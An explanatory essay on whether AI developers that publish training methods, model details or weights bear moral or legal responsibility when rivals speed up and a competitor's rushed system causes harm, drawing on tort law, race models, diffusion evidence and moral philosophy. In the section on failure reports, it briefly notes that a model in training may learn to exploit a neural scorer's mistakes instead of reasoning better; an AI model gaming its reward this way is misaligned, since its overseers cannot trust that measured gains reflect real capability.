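# Responsibility for indirect risks created by publishing AI research or model details

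## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish papers on their training methods and facts about their models, and sometimes post a finished model online for anyone to download. Other developers use this material, and some move faster because of it. The question is whether the publisher bears responsibility when another company's system later does harm. It is partly a question of moral philosophy and partly one of law, chiefly tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue those who injured them.

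The hard version of the question involves three companies. Lab A publishes a training method. Lab B, which had been behind, uses it to catch up. Lab C, one of the leaders, sees its lead shrink, so it rushes its next system and cuts testing. Lab C's system then injures people who had no dealings with any of the three. Lab A did not work on that system and may not have known it existed.

This three-lab example goes back to two short pieces from August 2024 by the law professor Gabriel Weil. *The limits of liability* (2024) describes the pattern in general terms. A developer at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable current models, releases information about its model and how it was trained. Lagging labs narrow the gap, and the leading labs respond by moving faster with less caution. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) names the labs. Meta releases Llama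 4, then still a future model, and Chinese labs gain insights from it. This puts pressure on OpenAI, which releases a system that causes harm. Weil writes that using liability against the first lab in the general version would not be "appropriate or feasible", and that in the named version it is "just not plausible to hold Meta liable".

Weil also considers a case in which Meta makes the same release, but a terrorist group modifies Llama 4 and uses it to build a bioweapon. He thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable in that case. Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that being charitable does not excuse harm under ordinary tort principles, so giving the model away would not help Meta. The terrorist case is one of direct misuse, in which the person who does the harm uses the published model or method. In the OpenAI case, the harm comes from acceleration, in which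 rivals reach a capability sooner than they would have without the publication, and other companies react.

The verdict is interesting because Weil otherwise wants liability to reach very far. He wrote the second piece against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), which assigned tort law a subsidiary role. He imagines an AI system that recruits people into a risky drug trial by deception and injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 in damages to each. Suppose a jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each participant's compensation, even though the catastrophe never happened. Yet he would not hold Lab A liable for harm that did occur. He was still making the general case for liability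 in *The case for AI liability* (2025), and in October 2026 he proposed three changes to strengthen the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). The exception for Lab A gets only a few sentences in each of the 2024 pieces. Whether it is right in law is open to argument, and Weil himself infers from it that open release may need direct regulation.

The middle steps of the example have some basis in recent history. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model in early 2025, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released better ones, and nearly caught up again within months. As for Lab C, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) holds that competition gives AI companies an incentive to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety practices. But that claim is about incentives, and catching up can have many causes.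 *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a composite index at its release, and warns that such comparisons do not show that releasing weights affects capability.

### What a developer can publish, and what a rival gains

Publication here means making research findings, training methods, model details or model weights available to anyone outside the developer without restriction. It excludes letting customers query a model over the internet or lending a copy to a few chosen researchers.

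The least a developer can publish is the news that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. As Ketan Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported that o1 scored between 74 and 93 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI added that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time to think. A rival could learn from this that the direction was worth a large investment, but not how to reproduce the model.

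A published method tells other developers more about how to build a model. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model described how reinforcement learning can draw out reasoning. Ramakrishnan uses that paper to help explain a technique in which a model generates many candidate solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, and training then reinforces the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. Another developer can try the same procedure on its own model. Such knowledge is commercially valuable. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), better training methods improve performance without more data or computing power, which gives their owners a reason to keep them from competitors.

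Model details are facts about how a developer built a particular model: its architecture (the high-level structure that organises its numbers), its data, its training steps and settings, and the computing power used. They can spare a rival some of the trial runs needed to find choices that work. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) lists several of them among the components that help others replicate a model, along with the technical paper, the training code and records of how the error fell during training. Solaiman puts components that help outsiders analyse a model's risks, such as documentation of its training data, in a separate group, but notes that the two groups overlap because nobody can replicate the same model without its original data. A developer that publishes records so that outsiders can check its model's safety may therefore also be helping its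 competitors.

Complete code lets a rival run what would otherwise only be described. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that full access lets others reproduce the work and build on it. Outsiders largely cannot run code that depends on software libraries available only inside the company.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run the model or alter it, including by training it further and stripping out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Recipients also avoid the expense of developing the model themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips for running a compressed form of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model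 of 2024, at about $200,000, not including servers.

Yet releasing weights does not release everything earlier in the list, since a developer can still keep the training data and documentation to itself. A rival also doesn't receive the tools, computing infrastructure and assurances of reliability that turn a model into a service. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point against the idea that customers are buying weights. So the list is only roughly a ladder. If Lab B wants to build a better model of its own, it may get more from a good methods paper than from downloading the weights, while a terrorist group would usually prefer the weights.

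### Four questions about responsibility

People who disagree about Lab A may be answering different questions. Solaiman reports that researchers on language AI split about evenly over whether developers are ethically responsible for the misuse of systems they release. A researcher who answers yes might mean that the release helped cause the harm, that the developer should not have released the system, or that the developer deserves blame for what the user did. Whether a court should make the developer pay is a separate question.

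- Causal contribution: would the harm have happened anyway, as soon and as badly, if Lab A had not published? This is a matter of fact, and answering it takes a comparison with the counterfactual, the course that events would have taken without the publication.
- Wrongness: should Lab A have published, given what it knew or could have found out at the time, and given the good that publication could do?
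- Blame: is Lab A at fault for the later harm, when it was Lab C that chose to cut its testing?
- Liability: may a court or regulator make Lab A pay compensation, or make it stop?

If the method let Lab B catch up a year early, and Lab C would otherwise have finished its tests, then publishing the method contributed to the harm. Publishing may still have been right if the method made useful systems much cheaper and nobody had reason to expect Lab C to respond as it did.

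In a different version of the case, Lab A's managers publish partly because they expect Lab C to panic, but Lab B had worked out the method independently a week earlier. The publication makes no difference to what happens next, but it was still wrong to publish.

A lab can also act wrongly without being to blame for the harm that follows. Imagine that Lab A ignored warnings that amateurs would use its method to write malicious software. No amateur did, but Lab C rushed and people got hurt. Lab A acted badly, but many people would hesitate to blame it for the injuries because they did not result from the danger it ignored. More than one company can be to blame for the same harm. The blog post *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, complains that the debate over open-weight models often treats the release as the only decision that counts, even though the companies that build products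 on a model, and the people who use those products, control choices of their own.

People can be legally liable without deserving blame. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite blasting. The neighbour has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions, which lawyers call strict liability. A court may also reject a claim against a publisher who behaved badly, because the harm is too remote from the publication or because the law protects the publication as speech. Preventing harm is a separate matter from compensating for it. A legislature can forbid a kind of release, or fine a developer that skips a required assessment, before anyone is injured. When Weil says it is neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first lab liable, he is addressing compensation. Lab A may still have contributed to the harm and been wrong to publish.

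### Negligence and externalities

Someone injured by Lab C's system who wants to sue Lab A in the United States would most likely claim negligence, which in Ramakrishnan's view is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The claim can succeed only if the claimant proves all of five things. The first is a duty of care, meaning that Lab A had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a class of people that includes the claimant. The second is breach, meaning that Lab A took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts weigh the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of safeguards, so a developer can take a reasonable risk without being negligent. The third is factual, or but-for, causation, meaning that the injury would not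 have happened without the publication. The fourth is proximate cause, meaning that the injury falls within the legal limit on which consequences of a careless act the actor must pay for. English lawyers call much the same limit remoteness. The fifth is damage of a kind that the law of negligence recognises. Bodily injury qualifies, but for purely economic or emotional harm a duty exists only in narrow circumstances.

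These elements only partly match the moral questions. Factual cause is close to causal contribution, and breach is the legal version of wrongness, measured against what a reasonable developer would do. Proximate cause has no exact moral equivalent. It plays part of the role that blame does, but judges also use it to limit liability.

Economists focus on incentives. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in the activity's price. On Weil's account, AI companies and their customers receive most of the gains from more capable systems while third parties bear most of the risk, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk bear its cost. A tax does this well for greenhouse gases because each ton's contribution to the risk is fairly well known, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI,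 he argues, it is hard to tell how much any single decision adds to the overall risk, but an injury should often be traceable to a particular system and its developer, which favours liability. Both remedies are hard to apply to Lab A's publication, because its contribution to the risk is unclear and the injury is traced to Lab C's system.

Publication also has external benefits. A research finding is what economists call a public good: any number of people can use it at once, and its discoverer can't easily stop them. Weil observes that markets tend to produce too few public goods. He is writing about safety research, but much of what Lab A might publish has the same features. In general, Weil would reward the benefits of AI development with grants and prizes and make developers pay for the risks. Applying this policy to a published training method would require estimating both its benefits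 and its risks.

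## How a publication speeds up rivals, and how to estimate by how much

Lab A contributed to the harm only if its publication helped Lab B reach the capability sooner, and this led Lab C to test less. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first step, but most of it shows how quickly rivals caught up rather than how much time a publication saved them. There is little evidence on the second step beyond mathematical models and a few historical parallels.

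### What rivals gain

Most research directions fail, so merely learning that one has worked can draw rivals into it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the phrase "four minute mile" for this effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A company can't easily withhold this knowledge, because selling a working product reveals that it works.

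A publication can also save rivals trial and error. Developers choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts, partly by running expensive tests. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that disclosing all the hyperparameters of a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 saves 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, based its settings for a smaller model on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. Cottier's best guess is that this shortened the project by two weeks.

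Reports of failure also help rivals. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's paper on R1 recorded two failed attempts from early in the project. DeepSeek also explained that it did not use a neural network to score the answers of R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, because in large-scale training a model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of reasoning better. Another lab that reads this can skip an experiment it might have spent weeks on.

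How much a rival gains from published code or weights depends on who the rival is. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished its model two months sooner, but Meta would have finished its replication only two weeks sooner, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. A rival can also use published weights for distillation, which means running the model, collecting its answers and training another model on them.

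Finally, a publication can attract the attention of investors and managers. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor accelerating the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software for large-scale training. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020, but Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak for about six weeks. They rose sharply in July, after people with access to the model through OpenAI's online interface posted demonstrations of it writing software. Letting people query a model is not publication in the sense used here, so some of the acceleration that followed the paper was not caused by it.

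Well-funded and poorly funded rivals lack different things. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not recognised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. For smaller groups, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, which a paper can reduce only a little. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, and notes that even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

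Leaders also read their rivals' papers. If Lab C can use Lab A's method as well as Lab B can, everyone speeds up and Lab C may keep its lead. So in the three-lab example, it matters whether the publication helped Lab B more than it helped Lab C.

### Why a smaller lead can mean less testing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

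A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ expresses how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains relatively little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives its system about an s − Δ chance of success. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two options are equally good for the runner-up when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, up to the maximum of 1.

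With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a publication helps the runner-up cut the lead to 0.3, the risk rises to 70 percent. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can take every precaution while its lead is 0.6, but the same publication would raise the risk from zero to 40 percent. In the three-lab example, Lab C is the leader and Lab B is the runner-up.

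Armstrong et al.'s "Racing to the Precipice" mainly examines what happens when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close.

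Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that more knowledge doesn't always increase the risk in their model. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capabilities and 42 percent when capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states developing a dangerous military technology such as a powerful AI system. Each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but better performance now only improves its chance of winning:

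Probability that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The new variable m is decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. If one state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50. Cutting safety by a small amount adds the same amount to performance, but makes a disaster more likely if the state wins. When m is low, the extra performance improves the state's chance of winning so little that it has no reason to take the risk.

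In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the case the paper plots, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is lower. An earlier abstract, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that Armstrong's result holds only when decisiveness is high.

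Two historical cases illustrate these effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that the race was close, prioritized its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, did not race. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that it is true.

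Both models describe what happens when competitors learn how capable their rivals are, not what happens when someone publishes a method. A methods paper also changes those capabilities, and it may change decisiveness (m) too. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect m to be low when developers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Publishing a method moves a field from the first situation towards the second. In their model the risk generally rises with m, so Lab A's paper could make the race more dangerous even if it didn't change Lab C's lead.

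AI companies, however, are in a somewhat different position from these two states. Several sell similar models at the same time, and coming second can still be profitable, which suggests that decisiveness and enmity are lower than in a race for a decisive weapon. But when several competitors release systems, the loser's carelessness matters as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivalry is moderate, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. By that logic, Lab B's own system might cause the accident.

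According to the models, a publication that narrows the gap between close competitors can make them less cautious, especially if a small lead decides the outcome. The models don't show how likely a real company is to cut its testing.

### GPT-3 and its followers, 2020 to 2022

Cottier's study is the most detailed attempt to measure how a large language model spread. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models, recorded when each appeared and what it cost, and consulted people who had worked on such models. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was the first to both replicate GPT-3 and make an equally good model available, releasing OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

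Neither figure measures acceleration. DeepMind seems to have been developing predecessors of Gopher before OpenAI announced GPT-3, so it might have finished Gopher at about the same time anyway. The 23 months were probably due more to the price of computing power than to missing information. Cottier estimates the total computing cost of GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, at $49 million, and that of Meta's replication at $6 million. Much of the difference came from better chips, though by then published findings and free software had also made the work easier.

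Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3's publication sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He first extrapolated earlier trends in the computing power developers used for training, which implied that a model like GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared about 11 months later. He then considered what researchers had told him. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to build larger models. A researcher at another lab thought it had moved other companies forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier lowered his central estimate and widened the interval, since he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

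The result is an informed judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and the wide interval fairly reflects that. Cottier could not tell whether the push came from the paper, from the excitement some weeks later or from inside information. He also estimates that, without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have taken six months to make the same discovery. He derived this from the first estimate, so it is not independent evidence.

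### Patents published 18 months early

Comparisons with a control group are available only outside AI. Until 2000, American inventors could keep a patent application secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average. Under a 1999 law, the patent office then began publishing most new applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used this change to measure the effect of publishing about a year and a half earlier.

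They compared American patents with their European "twins", which are applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office had already required publication at 18 months before the American change. Trends in a technology and the quality of an invention should affect both twins. If later inventors cite the American twin more often after the change but cite the European twin about as often as before, earlier publication in America is the likely reason. The sample in the 2022 working paper contained 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003.

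Hegde and colleagues found that American patents received 5.7 percent more citations over five years and 14.7 percent more over ten, and got their first few citations in 25 to 29 percent less time. Part of that drop in time is automatic, because the researchers counted from the filing date and nobody can cite an application before it is public. They found no effect when they tested a fictitious earlier date for the law, so an existing trend is less likely to explain the results.

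Earlier publication also seems to have prevented duplicated work. Technological overlap fell by 2.1 percent among the most similar patents but rose by about 12 percent among those in the middle of the similarity range. Inventors apparently repeated less of others' work and borrowed more from work further from their own. In a separate comparison without the European twins, applicants abandoned up to 5.2 percent fewer applications. Companies in fields where the law brought publication forward the most also increased their research spending. A company with one standard deviation more exposure, or about 16 months, spent 4 percent more.

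This is much better evidence that publication itself speeds up other people's work than exists for any AI paper. It is uncertain how far the effect sizes apply to AI. The effect there may be larger, because a patent stops readers from freely using what they have learned, whereas a rival can usually apply a published training method at once. The European office had also already published the same inventions, so the American figures reflect only the effect of a second publication. But the effect in AI could also be smaller, because AI researchers have many other ways to learn what competitors are doing, and few of their secrets last for 18 months. The study also did not measure how carefully anyone developed or tested products.

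The findings on duplication complicate the case against Lab A. If Lab B no longer has to rediscover the method, society avoids paying for the same research twice. Lab B can also spend the savings on the next improvement, which adds to the pressure on Lab C.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the present gap

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its paper on R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company also released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, along with six smaller models distilled from R1 and the code for running them. It did not release the training data or all the settings, so other groups had to work out the missing parts. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys what those groups did in the first hundred days.

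The survey describes eight datasets that outside groups built for teaching models to reason, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. All eight groups drew at least in part on reasoning that R1 had generated. Some of the results were as good as DeepSeek's own. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters (learned numbers) scored 72.6 percent. Two outside projects that started from models of the same size and family scored 72.7 and 73.0 percent. These groups used the weights, or answers from the running model, at least as much as the paper.

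Other projects tried the method. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which tested whether reinforcement learning could make small models behave like R1-Zero, and TinyZero, from Berkeley, which aimed to do this cheaply. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described R1's training procedure as the de facto reference for this kind of work.

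So other developers started using the publication within weeks and kept using it, but this does not show that a leading competitor reached a new capability sooner. Most of these projects trained small models to do what R1 and o1 could already do. OpenAI had demonstrated reasoning models four months before R1, and several companies were already working on their own. The publication may have had more influence on business strategy. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese labs began to release their weights after R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

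Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models show how fast followers catch up. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The researchers think these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest models.

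The lag in particular skills is often longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

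None of these figures isolates the effect of publication, but they suggest a rough ceiling for it. The leading companies keep most of their methods and all the weights of their best models secret, and followers still catch up in four to seven months. If a leading company published everything on the day it released a model, it could hardly save its closest followers more time than that. The ceiling would be higher for labs further behind, and for a discovery that outsiders could not infer from using the product. It would also be higher if a company published a method as soon as it found it, many months before selling anything based on it.

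### Ruling out other explanations

Lab B may have caught up for reasons unrelated to Lab A's paper, such as distillation from a competitor's product. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude, whose weights are not public. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, in this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. If Lab B learned mainly from the outputs of Lab C's product, Lab C's lead would have shrunk without any publication. Account records could show whether this happened. If Lab B instead distilled a model whose weights Lab A had posted, the release of those weights, rather than the paper, helped Lab B catch up.

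Knowledge also spreads between labs when researchers change jobs or gossip with people at other companies. Comparing Lab B's system with the paper helps show where Lab B got its information. If Lab B used the published settings, as EleutherAI did with GPT-3's, they probably came from the paper. If its system matches Lab A's in details that the paper left out, Lab B must have learned them somewhere else, and a recent hire from Lab A would be a plausible source.

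Independent discovery is harder to rule out. Project records can show when Lab B started and what it had already tried. DeepSeek, for example, had done earlier research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so R1 can't have been purely a reaction to o1. Outsiders can also infer a method from a product. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead and the others identify its main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap, taking half as long with each generation. On this account, secrecy delays rivals by less each generation.

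The patent study used the European twins to estimate what would have happened without earlier publication. AI papers offer no such comparison, because everyone can read them on the same day. The closest substitute is a paper whose publication was deliberately delayed. Cottier believes that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate precisely by how much.

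For a particular rival, the most practical approach is to reconstruct its project and identify the steps the publication made unnecessary. Suppose Lab B was already working on a similar method and had five months of experiments left when Lab A's paper appeared. The paper saved Lab B at most five months. It saved less if Lab B repeated some of the experiments to check the results, and nothing if Lab B was waiting for chips that whole time.

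### An illustrative estimate for the three-lab example

The size of Lab A's contribution can be written as a product of probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and no study has measured them for an actual publication.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that Lab B uses the paper to catch up | 0.8 |
| Chance that Lab C then cuts testing because its lead has shrunk | 0.3 |
| Added risk of an accident if Lab C cuts testing | 0.5 percentage points |
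| Risk of an accident without the publication | 2 percent |
| Cost of an accident | $10 billion |

Multiplying the first three values gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 percentage points, so the publication raises the risk of an accident from 2 percent to 2.12 percent. Since an accident would cost $10 billion, the publication adds $12 million to the existing $200 million of expected harm.

Some of these inputs are much better supported than others. The 0.8 for the use of the paper is plausible because other groups took up R1 quickly, though using a paper is easier than catching up with its help. The 0.3 for Lab C's reaction is a guess, and it should count only cases in which Lab C would have tested properly without the publication, not those in which it would have cut its tests anyway to meet a deadline. The added accident risk is also a guess, and depends on what the skipped tests would have found.

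Small changes in each guess can together change the estimate a lot. With values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points, the expected harm is $800,000. With 0.95, 0.6 and 2 points, it is $114 million. The expected harm could be negative if the publication showed competitors that they were far apart and they relaxed, as can happen in the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of publication, including benefits to people who defend against attacks.

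An investigation after an accident can change the estimate of the publication's share. Suppose it establishes that Lab B caught up because of the paper and that Lab C cut its tests in response. Those two steps are then certain. The risk of an accident was 2.5 percent, instead of 2 percent without the publication, so the chance that the accident would not have happened without the publication is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or one in five. Before the two steps were known, that chance was about 6 percent.

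Replaceability lowers all of these numbers. If there was a 50 percent chance that someone else would have published the same method at once, the added risk falls to 0.06 points and the expected harm to $6 million. Whether this also halves Lab A's responsibility is a moral question. If the other publication would have come later, say six months after Lab A's, the result depends on Lab C's schedule. If Lab C was due to release its system in three months, the later paper would have come too late to affect its testing, so Lab A's contribution is not reduced. If the release was 18 months away, Lab B might have caught up in time anyway and put much the same pressure on Lab C.

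## Moral responsibility for a small or replaceable contribution

A developer accused of speeding up its rivals can answer that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Written out in full, the defence runs as follows:

1. Without Lab A's publication, the same people would have suffered the same harm.
2. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
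3. So the harm gives no reason to call Lab A's publication wrong.

Lab A can seldom be sure that the harm would have happened anyway. Even if it were, the conclusion would follow only if the principle in the second line is true, and philosophers have debated that principle for fifty years.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not be doing this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen could use the same excuse, because someone is always willing to take such a job. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from them,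 but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

Glover separates the claim that someone else would do the same thing anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, they have moral doubts and change their method. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done anyone a noticeable harm. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. By this principle, a lab can't excuse its paper on the grounds that it was only one of hundreds that helped another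 lab.

A lab whose rival was about to publish the same paper might argue that its own decision to publish made no difference. One might respond by asking what would happen if every lab published whatever it liked. Glover doubts that this helps, and cites an argument by David Lyons. To be fair, the question must include the lab's full situation, and so ask what would happen if every lab published in cases where another lab would otherwise have done so. Nothing would change in that case either.

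Glover himself replies by pointing to side effects. Even if the weapons research goes ahead regardless, a scientist who turns down the job could do something useful instead, while the person who takes it might not have. His refusal might also make such work less respectable among his colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, each person who stops buying a currency makes the next person less willing to buy it. Publication can work like this too. Several Chinese developers began to release their weights after DeepSeek released R1, so a leading lab's decision may change what other labs publish later, even if the method would have come out anyway. The effect is larger for a prominent lab. Similarly, Glover remarks that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while most people attract much less attention.

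But he admits that side effects will not always outweigh the opposing reasons. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no harm by taking the job.

Bernard Williams rejected the idea that only the outcome matters. His *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the colleague answers that refusing will not make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian seems bound to tell George to accept. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Williams objected that this reasoning makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that nobody can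 think this way and keep their integrity.

Glover was not persuaded by this concern for one's own part in events, which he compares with a line from Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. He objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He also thinks we tend to confuse judging an act with judging a person, when we can admire someone's character and still think their decision was wrong.

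Williams's argument fits an individual researcher better than it fits Lab A. If a researcher refuses to help write a paper because she thinks it is dangerous, her position is much like George's, and her refusal is not foolish just because a colleague will write the paper. A company's decision is harder to defend on grounds of personal integrity, and outsiders mainly want to know how it will affect them.

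### Harms that several acts cause together

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In one of his cases, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, but that conclusion follows if an act is wrong only when it makes things worse.

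The chapter's best-known case is the harmless torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. Each turn is too slight to feel, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were acting as wrongly as before. His preferred explanation was that each of them adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. For readers who doubt that pain can get worse without anyone noticing, he offered a second explanation, that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

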